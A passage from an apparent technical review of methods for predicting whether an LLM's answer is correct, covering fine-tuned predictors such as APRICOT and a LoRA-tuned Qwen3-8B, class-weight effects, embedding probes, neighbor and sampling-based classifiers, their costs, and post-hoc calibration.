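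APRICOT has the best Brier score in all four rows, but the scores also show that it learned little about GPT-3.5, the stronger target model. A predictor that always output GPT-3.5's accuracy, 0.85, would score about 0.13, and APRICOT scored 0.12. In the other three rows, a constant prediction would score 0.24 or 0.25, and APRICOT's 0.18 is a clear improvement.

### Asking a larger model for "yes" or "no"

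Xiao and colleagues start from Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose generative language model from 2025. They tell it that it is grading a named target model's responses, show it the question and the response, and ask for "yes" or "no" in lowercase. The score is the probability that Qwen3-8B assigns to "yes" as the next token. This is P(True), except that a different model judges the response, and training then improves its judgments.

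Each training example is the same prompt with the correct "yes" or "no" at the end. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on that one token, so Qwen3-8B doesn't learn to imitate the question or the response. For an answer with grade $y$ and score $s$, it is

$$-\,y \ln s - (1-y)\ln(1-s),$$

if the small probability of any word other than "yes" or "no" is ignored.

Changing all 8 billion parameters would take a lot of memory, so Xiao and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to some of them. If $W$ is one of the model's matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA replaces it with

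$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. Here $r$ is 32 and $\alpha$ is 16. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the correction has 262,144 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the original, or 1.6%. Xiao and colleagues apply it only to the query and value matrices, two of the sets of matrices that control how the model combines information from different words.

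They train for one pass through about 10,000 graded answers, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16. The batch size strongly affected calibration. The table shows some of their results for predictors of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. Accuracy is the share of answers for which the predictor's score fell on the correct side of 0.5.

| Batch size | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
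| ECE | 0.146 | 0.066 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.102 |
| Accuracy | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.792 | 0.788 | 0.750 |

With one pass through the data, a batch size of 1 gives about 10,000 updates, 16 gives about 625 and 128 gives only about 78. The predictor trained with a batch size of 128 has probably learned too little, and the one trained with a batch size of 1 has probably become overconfident. But a batch size of 1 also gives the most accurate predictor, so someone who plans to recalibrate the scores afterward might prefer a batch size smaller than 16.

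### One target model's record or eight

Xiao and colleagues trained two kinds of predictor with this recipe. A specific correctness model learns from the graded answers of a single target model. A generalized correctness model learns from roughly 80,000 answers in total from eight target models, with the target model's name in each prompt. The eight models have 3 to 72 billion parameters and date from 2024 and 2025. Each cell gives the AUROC after training on one target model's answers, then after training on the answers of all eight.

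| Target model | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.864 / 0.894 | 0.912 / 0.944 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.848 / 0.878 | 0.888 / 0.924 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 / 0.890 | 0.896 / 0.905 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 / 0.867 | 0.888 / 0.928 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 / 0.865 | 0.844 / 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.806 / 0.844 | 0.865 / 0.912 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.803 / 0.849 | 0.800 / 0.819 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.776 / 0.840 | 0.861 / 0.891 |

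Training on eight records improved AUROC in all 16 cases, by an average of 0.041 on MMLU and 0.031 on TriviaQA. Calibration hardly changed, since the average ECE was already below 0.03 for both kinds of predictor. On Spider, a test of writing database queries, training on six records instead of one also raised AUROC, from 0.838 to 0.891 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.901 to 0.929 for Llama3.1-8B.

On MMLU, the four largest target models gained the most (0.038 to 0.064, against 0.030 to 0.033 for the four smallest). A likely reason is that larger models make fewer mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B got 83.5% of the MMLU questions right, so only about 1,650 of the 10,000 answers in its own record are wrong, and the other models' records add many more wrong answers. The pattern doesn't hold on TriviaQA, where Llama3-70B gained less than most of the smaller models.

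Part of the improvement comes from longer training. In one pass through eight times as much data, the generalized predictor gets eight times as many updates as a specific one. To check this, Xiao and colleagues also trained both kinds for Llama3.1-8B until the validation loss began to rise. The specific predictor then reached an AUROC of 0.894, slightly above the generalized one's score after a single pass, and the generalized one reached 0.912. The gap shrank from 0.033 to 0.018. So the other models' records do help, but a builder with records from only one model should train for more than one pass before concluding that more target models are necessary.

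Training on more subjects can also help. For the two target models tested, a predictor trained on both MMLU and TriviaQA had an AUROC 0.005 to 0.011 higher on each dataset than predictors trained on only one. However, the ECE for Llama3.1-8B on TriviaQA worsened from 0.029 to 0.046.

Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, fine-tuned BERT, an older and smaller encoder, to read five or seven target models' answers to the same question together and output a score for each. The predictor can lower its scores if the answers disagree. This did well against existing methods, but the version that performed best most often across target models, datasets and prompts read only a single model's answer. Reading all the answers also requires every target model to answer every question whenever the predictor is used, whereas Xiao and colleagues need the extra models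 only for training.

### Is 8 billion parameters still small?

Xiao and colleagues report that their predictor takes about 0.125 seconds per answer, or 7.3 minutes for a test set of 3,511. At that rate, one copy can score about 690,000 answers a day. It is fast because it reads the question and answer in one pass and generates no text, while the target model generates its answer one token at a time, and its MMLU answers averaged 198 tokens.

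Whether the predictor counts as lightweight depends on the target model. Llama3-70B has about nine times as many parameters as the predictor, and scoring its answers takes little compute compared with generating them. But Qwen2.5-3B has fewer than half as many parameters as the predictor. An operator using a target model that small might do better to run a larger one without the predictor.

For many users, memory is a bigger obstacle than speed. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-8B takes 16 gigabytes and needs a graphics card with a lot of memory, while an encoder of APRICOT's size takes 0.4 gigabytes and could run on an ordinary laptop.

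The larger model, however, knows many more facts, so it can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong without having learned anything about the target model. It can also read longer answers. Some of the math answers Xiao and colleagues collected were over 1,000 tokens long, and APRICOT's encoder would have cut them off at 512, often before the final result.

It isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from the predictor's size. The AUROC figures for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA are mostly higher than APRICOT's, but the two papers used different target models, prompts and grading, and neither trained both sizes of predictor on the same answers. Since the small encoder takes so little compute to train, it makes sense to try that first and use the larger model only if it does clearly better on the same test questions.

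### How class weights distort the score

When most of the target model's answers are right, the predictor may learn to label every answer right. This risk is the usual reason for weighting the loss, as Ulmer and colleagues did for the right-or-wrong version of APRICOT, using scikit-learn's "balanced" setting. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.utils.class_weight.compute_class_weight*, this setting gives each example a weight equal to the total number of examples divided by the product of the number of classes and the number of examples in its class. With 10,200 right answers and 1,800 wrong ones, a right answer gets a weight of $12{,}000/(2 \times 10{,}200) = 0.588$ and a wrong one gets $12{,}000/(2 \times 1{,}800) = 3.33$.

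To see the effect, write $w_1$ for the weight of a right answer, $w_0$ for that of a wrong one and $p$ for the true probability that an answer is right. The expected loss at score $s$ is

$$-\,w_1\,p \ln s - w_0\,(1-p)\ln(1-s).$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the earlier formula in a form that holds for any pair of weights:

$$s = \frac{w_1\,p}{w_1\,p + w_0\,(1-p)}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{w_1}{w_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

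The second form shows that the weights multiply the odds of being right by $w_1/w_0$, which is 0.176 here. This is why a true probability of 0.85 became 0.50 in the earlier example. A true 0.50 becomes 0.15, and a true 0.99 becomes 0.95. Deleting right answers until the two classes are equal in size has the same effect, because keeping 1,800 of 10,200 right answers also multiplies the odds by 0.176.

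To undo the distortion, divide the odds by the same factor:

$$p = \frac{w_0\,s}{w_0\,s + w_1\,(1-s)}.$$

The correction then turns a score of 0.50 back into 0.85. It needs no new data, but it is exact only if the predictor's scores are the ones that minimize the weighted loss. An overfitted predictor will still need recalibrating on held-out answers.

It is usually better to train without class weights. They make sense for a classifier that must output "right" or "wrong" and would otherwise output "right" every time. A confidence predictor outputs a probability, so an operator who wants to catch more mistakes can raise the threshold for accepting an answer.

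Ulmer and colleagues didn't test the right-or-wrong version without weights, so we can only infer that the weights caused much of its high ECE. Results from Xia and colleagues support that inference and suggest that right-or-wrong labels aren't the problem in themselves. They trained BERT on right-or-wrong labels with unweighted cross-entropy and ran APRICOT on the same data, which came from five target models of 27 to 72 billion parameters answering Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The ECE was between about 0.03 and 0.15 for the unweighted predictor and mostly between 0.08 and 0.16 for APRICOT, and the unweighted predictor did better in most comparisons.

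Xia and colleagues also tried focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by $(1-q)^2$, where $q$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the actual grade. Examples that the predictor already gets right therefore add little to the loss. Focal loss also distorts the scores, but toward 0.5 from both sides. At the minimum of the expected loss, a true probability of 0.85 becomes a score of about 0.66. Focal loss still beat plain cross-entropy in most of their settings. The most likely explanation is that the predictors trained with plain cross-entropy were overconfident and the distortion happened to offset this. Measuring the overconfidence and correcting it would be more dependable.

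### A rerun of APRICOT that failed

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) ran APRICOT as a baseline for their own method in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano as the target models and took questions from CommonsenseQA, Natural Questions, SciQ (multiple-choice science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They trained the predictor with the default settings in Ulmer and colleagues' code and averaged the results over five runs.

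Fine-tuning didn't work. The AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.54 in all 12 combinations, which is no better than guessing, and it was below 0.5 in nine of them. The ECE ranged from 0.011 to 0.966.

Mbacke and colleagues concede that tuning APRICOT separately for each task would probably have improved it. They call the comparison fair because their own method needs no tuning, which is a little generous, since it chooses its classifier's settings by cross-validation. Ulmer and colleagues searched for a learning rate and weight decay in every case. The command on Parameter Lab's model card sets both values explicitly, so anyone who runs the code without them gets different settings from the published ones.

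Poor training settings could well explain the AUROC. If the learning rate is too high, a small encoder can lose what it learned in pretraining and give nearly the same output for every text. SciQ is easy for these target models, so a shortage of wrong answers could also contribute there, but it can't be the main cause because the predictor did just as badly on harder questions.

Poor settings are a much less plausible explanation for the ECE. A predictor that learns nothing about individual answers should still learn the average label, so its ECE should be close to zero. The ECE for GPT-4.1 on SciQ was 0.966, which is possible only if nearly all the scores were at one end of the scale and nearly all the outcomes at the other. GPT-4.1 can't have been wrong on 97% of four-option science questions, since guessing would get a quarter of them right. The predictor must have given scores near 0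 to answers that were almost all correct.

This looks like a reversed scale. The labels could have been swapped, or the code could have read the probability of "wrong" where it needed the probability of "right". Suppose that the target model's accuracy is $a$ and that a reversed predictor outputs the share of wrong answers, $1-a$, every time. Its ECE would be $|1-2a|$. Working backward from the reported figures gives these accuracies:

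| Dataset | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83% | 79% | 73% |
| SimpleQA | 34% | 12% | 3% |

Each ECE is consistent with two accuracies, one above 50% and one below. The table uses the higher one for the multiple-choice datasets and the lower one for SimpleQA, which is designed to be hard. These accuracies are plausible and fall with model size, as expected. The paper doesn't report the real accuracies, so this explanation is only a guess, but it fits better than bad luck with the learning rate alone. There were probably two separate faults, because reversing the scores would fix most of the calibration error but still leave an AUROC of at most 0.59.

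The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether APRICOT can work on GPT-4.1. The run by Xia and colleagues didn't collapse in this way, but its results weren't impressive either. Llama 3.1 70B answered fewer than 40% of the Natural Questions correctly, so a predictor that always gave that accuracy as its confidence would have had a Brier score below 0.24. APRICOT scored between 0.23 and 0.24 with three of the four prompt styles. Xia and colleagues trained it on only 2,000 questions, a sixth as many as Ulmer and colleagues used, and that may be too few for an encoder that reads raw text.

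A few quick checks would catch most failures of this kind before anyone relies on the scores:

- Compare the average score with the target model's accuracy. On a test set like the training set, they should be close. A large gap suggests reversed labels, class weights or a change in the data.
- Plot the scores. If they are nearly all the same, training has collapsed, and a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0001 is a reasonable next attempt for an encoder like APRICOT's.
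- Replace each score $s$ with $1-s$. If the ECE drops sharply, the scale is probably reversed.
- Train on 50 examples until the predictor has memorized them. If it can't, the fault is in the code or the settings and not in the amount of data.
- Compare the Brier score with $a(1-a)$, the score of a constant.
- Run one of the released predictors on the dataset it was trained for. If it doesn't come close to the published AUROC, the problem is in the test code.

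## Fitting a simple classifier on embeddings, past results and sampled answers

Fine-tuning changes the parameters of a language model, and the failed rerun of APRICOT shows that this can go badly wrong. A simpler approach leaves every language model as it is. It describes each question or answer with a fixed list of numbers, called features, and fits only a small classifier that turns the list into a probability. The usual choice is logistic regression. If the features are $x_1,\dots,x_d$, the score is

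$$s = \sigma(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training sets only the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$. An ordinary processor can do this quickly, and there are few settings to get wrong. The results depend mostly on the features, which researchers have taken from embeddings of the question, from the target model's record on similar questions and from repeated answers to the same question.

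### A probe on another model's embedding

In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a weaker open model can help predict whether a stronger one will answer correctly, without the weaker model having to answer anything itself.

1. The target model answers a set of questions, and a grader marks each answer right or wrong.
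2. The weaker model reads each question on its own. Its hidden states are combined into one vector, for example by averaging them over the tokens.
3. A probe learns to predict the grades from the vectors.
4. For a new question, the weaker model produces the vector and the probe turns it into a score. The target model doesn't have to run.

The vector reflects features such as the question's subject and style, and the probe learns which of these are associated with the target model's mistakes. Llama3-8B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe on them has 4,097 parameters, compared with about 200 million in APRICOT's encoder.

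Zhu and colleagues tried this on six benchmarks with two target models and fifteen embedding models. With embeddings from Llama3-8B, the AUROC was 0.834 on TriviaQA and 0.643 on MMLU. They also measured selective accuracy, the target model's accuracy on the questions that remain after the system declines those with low scores. It improved by 17.9% in the best case.

In Cacioli's experiment, Gemma 3 4B was consistently right or consistently wrong on most trivia questions, which helps explain how a predictor can do so well without seeing the answer. For these questions, the question alone is enough in principle to predict whether the model will be right, and the difficulty is telling which ones it gets right. This may be easier for trivia because the wording often makes it obvious that a subject is obscure. It is harder to tell from a question whether a model will make a mistake in a chain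 of reasoning, and Zhu and colleagues found a weaker signal on SuperGPQA, a benchmark that demands a lot of reasoning.

A larger embedding model didn't reliably make a better predictor. How well the embeddings separated the questions the target model got right from those it got wrong mattered more. This is not obvious in advance, so a builder should try several embedding models. Once the target model's answers have been graded, each attempt only requires embedding the questions and training a new probe. The builder should choose among the models using validation questions, because the best of fifteen models on the test set will look better than it really is.

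The results held up under different sampling settings, proportions of right answers and ways of combining the hidden states, although the probes transferred poorly between datasets. The method's main weakness is that it has no information about what the target model computes when it reads a particular question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the target model's hidden states after the question and before the first token of the answer. The probes outperformed black-box baselines in three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The target model's hidden states probably contain information about its abilities that another model's embedding lacks, but most APIs don't provide these states.

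A classifier can also use an embedding of the answer, but then it can't give a score before the target model answers. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (2026) describes one such classifier. An open model reads the prompt and the response, and the classifier receives hidden states from the open model's middle layer along with statistics of its token probabilities. Because these probabilities come from the open model, they measure how surprising it finds the text rather than how confident the target model was.

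Some evidence suggests that reading the model's answer helps a classifier most on technical tasks. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) measured the target model's confidence by asking it 20 times whether it could succeed. A deliberately weak text classifier predicted correctness about as well as that confidence measure, or better, on three of six benchmarks. A version that read the attempted answer beat the measure on two more, SciCode (scientific programming) and OmniMath (competition mathematics).

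### The target model's record on similar questions

An embedding can also be used to find past questions similar to a new one. If the target model got most of them right, it will probably get the new one right as well. Mbacke and colleagues combine this record with existing uncertainty scores in one classifier.

1. Divide the graded questions into a training set and a reference set. The two have to be separate, because otherwise each training question would find itself as its own nearest neighbor and the classifier could simply copy the grade.
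2. Embed every question, and for each training question find the 20 reference questions with the highest cosine similarity. (This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it is 1 when they point the same way.)
3. List the 20 grades and the 20 similarities, and add the mean and standard deviation of each list. That makes 44 features.
4. Add any uncertainty scores available for the target model's answer.
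5. Fit a logistic regression and a random forest, and keep whichever has the better AUROC.

A made-up example with five neighbors shows what the classifier gets. Suppose the new question is "Which river flows through Vienna?"

| Nearest reference questions | Similarity | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Which river flows through Budapest? | 0.92 | 1 |
| On which river does Belgrade stand? | 0.88 | 1 |
| Which river flows through Ljubljana? | 0.85 | 0 |
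| Which river flows through Prague? | 0.80 | 1 |
| Which lake lies between Austria and Hungary? | 0.75 | 0 |

The grades have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.55, and the similarities have a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Suppose also that the target model's P(True) is 0.90 and that 20 sampled answers fall into groups of 14, 4 and 2 by meaning, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.80. The full list of features is then

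$$x = (\underbrace{0.90,\ 0.80}_{\text{scores}},\ \underbrace{1, 1, 0, 1, 0}_{\text{grades}},\ \underbrace{0.60,\ 0.55}_{\text{mean, s.d.}},\ \underbrace{0.92,\ 0.88,\ 0.85,\ 0.80,\ 0.75}_{\text{similarities}},\ \underbrace{0.84,\ 0.07}_{\text{mean, s.d.}}).$$

Mbacke and colleagues fit their logistic regression with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero. Suppose three weights remain nonzero, 2 for P(True), $-1$ for semantic entropy and 2 for the mean grade, and the constant is $-1.5$. If P(True) is 0.90, semantic entropy is 0.8 and the mean grade is 0.6, the sum is $-1.5 + 1.8 - 0.8 + 1.2 = 0.7$, and the score is $\sigma(0.7) = 0.67$. The score is lower than P(True) because the target model's past results are mixed and its sampled answers differ in meaning.

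Some of the features are redundant. The mean grade can be computed from the individual grades, and when the grades are all zeros and ones, the standard deviation can be computed from the mean. The mean is still useful to a logistic regression, because one weight on it can replace 20 weights on the individual grades. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, can learn rules that a weighted sum can't express, such as using the neighbors' grades only when the neighbors are very similar.

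The table gives AUROC for GPT-4.1, the largest of the three target models. P(True) here is a probability that the model outputs when asked about its own answer. The sampling column shows the best result from several measures, including semantic entropy, of how much 20 extra answers vary.

| Dataset | P(True) | Best sampling score | Classifier: P(True) and neighbors | Classifier: sampling scores added |
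|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.782 |

On SimpleQA, the full classifier far outperforms P(True), but nearly all of the gain comes from the sampled answers. Without them, its AUROC drops from 0.782 to 0.667, while the best sampling score alone reaches 0.769 with no training. The sampled answers also account for most of the average gain across the three target models and four datasets. The classifier with P(True) and the neighbors' record improves on P(True) by 0.015, and the sampling scores add another 0.057.

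The 0.015 improvement probably comes from the neighbors, since a logistic regression on P(True) alone would rescale the scores without changing their order. It is unclear what the neighbors add once the sampled answers are available, because Mbacke and colleagues don't report a classifier that has all the uncertainty scores but no neighbors. A builder would need that comparison to decide whether a reference set is worth maintaining.

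The more dependable benefit is not having to choose a score in advance. P(True) is much better than the sampling scores on SciQ and much worse on SimpleQA. The full classifier beat both in 11 of the 12 combinations and was within 0.004 of the better one in the last. Its ECE never exceeded 0.04, although rescaling P(True) with a single number often gave an ECE just as low. The classifier also helped with Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, raising AUROC on Natural Questions to 0.796 from 0.762 with the best sampling score.

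Choosing a diverse reference set worked only slightly better than choosing one at random. Adding the question's embedding to the features didn't consistently help, and Mbacke and colleagues suspect that so many extra dimensions would need more data or a more complex classifier. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' results on TriviaQA, because their probe used only the embedding, while here the neighbors' grades already carry some of the same information.

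### Learning from several answers to the same question

Semantic entropy and self-consistency use a fixed formula to reduce a set of answers to one number. Two projects from 2024 instead trained a classifier to learn how disagreement between answers relates to mistakes. The classifier's scores estimate correctness because its training labels were grades, but its features describe the target model's behavior. In that sense, these predictors use the model's internal confidence as evidence, which a predictor that reads only the text of one answer can't do.

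Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, provoke disagreement by altering the prompt. A model that is sure of its answer should keep it when the changes don't affect the meaning. They collect five answers in each of five ways:

- repeat the same prompt with different sampling methods;
- translate the text into French and back;
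- reorder the sentences that mention named people, places or things;
- repeat one of those sentences;
- delete common words such as "the".

The changes apply to the passage that comes with the question, or to the question if there is no passage. Each set of five answers produces two features, the number of different meanings and the average overlap in wording. An eleventh feature comes from splitting one long answer into two parts and measuring how strongly they contradict each other. A logistic regression is then trained on 1,000 graded questions.

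For GPT-4, the classifier's AUROC on four question-answering datasets was between 0.91 and 0.96, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 for the best of seven untrained scores. The advantage was larger for Llama 2 13B, where the classifier had 0.83 to 0.92 and the best untrained score had 0.74 to 0.79. On summaries written by BART, an older and smaller model, simple word overlap did slightly better than the classifier. With only 250 graded questions for training, the classifier's AUROC for GPT-4 on TriviaQA fell from 0.96 to 0.92, below the 0.94 that the model's average stated confidence achieved with no training.

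At least one of the comparisons with untrained scores can't be right, however. Pedapati and colleagues also report the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the system rejects more and more of the low-scored ones. If the target model's accuracy is $a$, even a perfect ordering gives an area of only

$$a + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{t}\,dt = a(1-\ln a),$$

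where $t$ is the share of answers kept. For Llama 2 on SQuAD, one of the untrained scores has an AUROC of 0.58 and an area of 0.28. A score that beats chance should normally have an area above $a$, so $a$ was probably no more than about 0.28, and the maximum area was about 0.64. The figure for the classifier is 0.68. The classifier and the untrained scores were probably not evaluated on the same answers or grades in that case, which makes the size of the advantage uncertain.

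The weights of the logistic regression show which of the 25 answers are worth collecting. For GPT-4 on SQuAD, only two features had non-negligible weights, and they came from reordering and repeating sentences. For Flan-UL2, an open model from Google, only reordering mattered. A builder could therefore collect all 25 answers for the training questions, drop the alterations with negligible weight, and then use perhaps five or ten answers per question. Cutting the answers per alteration from five to three lowered the AUROC by at most 0.03.

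Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models*, sample 30 answers to each question and have a neural network find the relevant patterns of agreement among them.

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector.
2. The answers become the nodes of a graph, with a connection between every pair. The weight of a connection is the cosine similarity of the two answers.
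3. A clustering algorithm groups the answers. Each node's only feature is the size rank of its group, such as "largest" or "second largest".
4. A graph neural network with three layers updates each node using the nodes it is connected to, giving similar answers more influence. It outputs a probability for every one of the 30 answers.

The network doesn't take the words or the embeddings themselves as input. Li and colleagues chose this partly so that the predictor would work on other subjects. They also argue that a small text model is unlikely to catch many of a much stronger model's mistakes. That is a good objection to a predictor that checks facts, but a weaker one to a predictor that learns where the target model tends to fail.

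The table shows AUROC for Llama3-8B. The untrained measure summarizes the same kind of similarity graph with a fixed formula.

| Dataset | Graph network | Untrained graph measure | APRICOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.842 | 0.723 |
| CoQA | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.751 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.732 | 0.667 | 0.657 |
| HotpotQA | 0.815 | 0.783 | 0.823 |

Li and colleagues highlight the rise from 0.72 to 0.86 on TriviaQA, but most of that comes from having 30 answers to compare. The untrained measure gets 0.842 from them. The trained network adds more on TruthfulQA, and more again for their other target model, Vicuna 7B, where the improvement over the untrained measure ranged from 0.024 to 0.127. (They ran APRICOT with default settings and it worked reasonably well, which makes it less likely that default settings alone caused the collapse in Mbacke and colleagues' rerun.)

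The network needs enough training data to outperform the untrained measure. On TriviaQA with Llama3-8B, its AUROC was 0.812 after training on 100 examples, worse than the untrained measure. It matched that measure at 500 examples and reached 0.860 at 4,000. A person checked the automatic grades for 600 questions from each of three datasets and agreed with 96% of them on TriviaQA, 92% on CoQA and 89% on HotpotQA. Measured against the human grades, the network's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.80 and the untrained measure's was 0.78.

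The most serious limitation is that the graph leaves out the words of the answers. A target model that repeats one wrong answer 30 times produces the same graph as one that repeats the right answer 30 times, so the network has to give both answers the same score. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for future work. More samples can't solve it, but features from another source, such as the target model's record on similar questions, might.

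Later work has extended both ideas. *GENUINE* (2025) trains a predictor that builds its graph from the grammatical structure of a single answer. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses graphs of reasoning paths and needs no training. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) applies graph networks to panels of models and uses an adaptation of Li and colleagues' method as a baseline.

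The most useful follow-up for a builder is a simpler study, *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026). It gave classifiers a wide range of existing scores, including agreement among ten sampled answers, token probabilities, stated confidence and P(True). The target models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the tasks included mathematics, factual questions, programming and long answers split into separate claims.

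The best classifier had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. Some improvements were small, such as 0.01 to 0.02 on programming tasks. Chauhan and colleagues point out that they picked the best single score using the test results, which favors the baseline. But the comparison also uses the best of four ways of combining the scores, so a classifier chosen beforehand may have a smaller advantage.

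Logistic regression offered the best balance of performance and stability. Some gains appeared with only 100 graded answers, and performance leveled off at 200 to 300 in most of the short-answer tests. Classifiers that used only black-box scores did nearly as well as those that used all the scores, while token probabilities from a single answer offered little benefit. Losing access to token probabilities therefore shouldn't matter much to someone who can generate the extra samples.

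### What each design costs

The table compares these designs with the fine-tuned predictors. Extra calls are those beyond the one that produces the answer.

| Design | Graded data | Extra calls to the target model per question | Can the score come before the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder or language model | 10,000 to 12,000 answers in the main tests | 0 | No |
| Probe on a question embedding | Probably thousands of answers | 0 | Yes |
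| Neighbors' record and P(True) | 4,326 to 10,000 questions per dataset, including the test set | 1 | No |
| The same with sampling scores | The same | 21 | No |
| Altered prompts (Pedapati and colleagues) | 1,000 questions | Up to 24 | No |
| Graph network (Li and colleagues) | At least 500 questions, with 30 graded answers each | 29 | No |
| Combined scores (Chauhan and colleagues) | 100 to 700 answers for short questions | 10, plus queries for stated confidence and P(True) | No |

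The training questions need the extra calls too. For 1,000 questions, the embedding probe needs 1,000 answers from the target model and the graph network needs 30,000. The designs that need the fewest grades therefore tend to need the most calls, so the cheaper choice depends on whether grading or generation costs more. If experts must grade legal or medical answers by hand, a few hundred grades and ten samples per question may well cost less than 10,000 grades. If a program can do the grading and the system handles a million questions a day, ten extra calls per question would be hard to justify, and the same money might pay for a better target model.

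The neighbors' record could be an alternative to the embedding probe for choosing between models before any of them answers, but Mbacke and colleagues didn't test the record without P(True).

If the confidence score isn't needed until after the model answers, a builder doesn't have to choose a design at the start. A single set of graded answers is enough to compare the embedding probe, the model's past results on similar questions and a fine-tuned encoder on the same test questions. Sampling ten more answers to a few hundred of those questions would then show whether sampling improves the predictions enough to justify the extra calls.

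## Calibrating the score and setting a threshold

Predictors of any design can still give scores that are too high or too low. Post-hoc calibration corrects a score $s$ by passing it through a simple function $g$. The builder fits $g$ on graded answers not used in training, because a predictor usually performs better on its training examples than on new ones. The builder then needs another set of graded answers to test the calibrated scores.

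### Four ways to rescale a score

Temperature scaling divides the log odds of the score by a single number $T$:

$$g(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right).$$

If $T$ is above 1, scores move toward 0.5. With $T = 2$, for example, 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.1 becomes 0.25. Platt scaling has two parameters:

$$g(s) = \sigma\!\left(a\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s} + b\right).$$

Platt scaling with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$ is temperature scaling. The constant $b$ can move all the scores up or down together. The class weights in the earlier example multiplied the odds of being right by 0.176, and Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = 1.73$ undoes this. Temperature scaling can't undo it, because it always leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5.

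The usual way to fit either function is to choose the parameters that minimize cross-entropy on the held-out answers. Both functions have so few parameters that a few hundred graded answers can be enough. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) used 200 questions per test.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as the score rises. It fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the grades. This can correct distortions of almost any shape, but it needs more data. *UCCI* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding when to call a larger model, gives a bound on the expected ECE that shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ graded answers, so halving the bound takes eight times as many answers.

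Spline calibration fits a smooth curve made of a few joined pieces. Xiao and colleagues used it for their main results, holding out 5% of each dataset, or about 700 answers, for calibration.

### What rescaling can and can't repair

Mbacke and colleagues applied temperature scaling to GPT-4.1's P(True) on Natural Questions. The ECE fell from 0.322 to 0.016, but the AUROC stayed at 0.715. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing $g$ cannot change it. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is strictly increasing when $a$ is positive.

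Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly, because it fits a step function and gives all the answers on the same step the same corrected score. In Shen's tests it reduced the average number of distinct scores from 20.2 to 5.3, which left an operator far fewer places to set a threshold.

On SimpleQA, temperature scaling only reduced the ECE of GPT-4.1's P(True) from 0.325 to 0.183. A result from Shen may explain this. If every score is above 0.5 and the target model's accuracy is below 0.5, no temperature can bring the average score down to the accuracy, so the ECE stays above 0.5 minus the accuracy. Judging by the failed APRICOT run, GPT-4.1 got about 34% of SimpleQA right, so the lower limit would be about 0.16.

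Shen's own tests show the same limit. They used confidence percentages stated by small open models on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA, but the arithmetic is the same for an external predictor's scores.

| Target model and test | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
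| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 26% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
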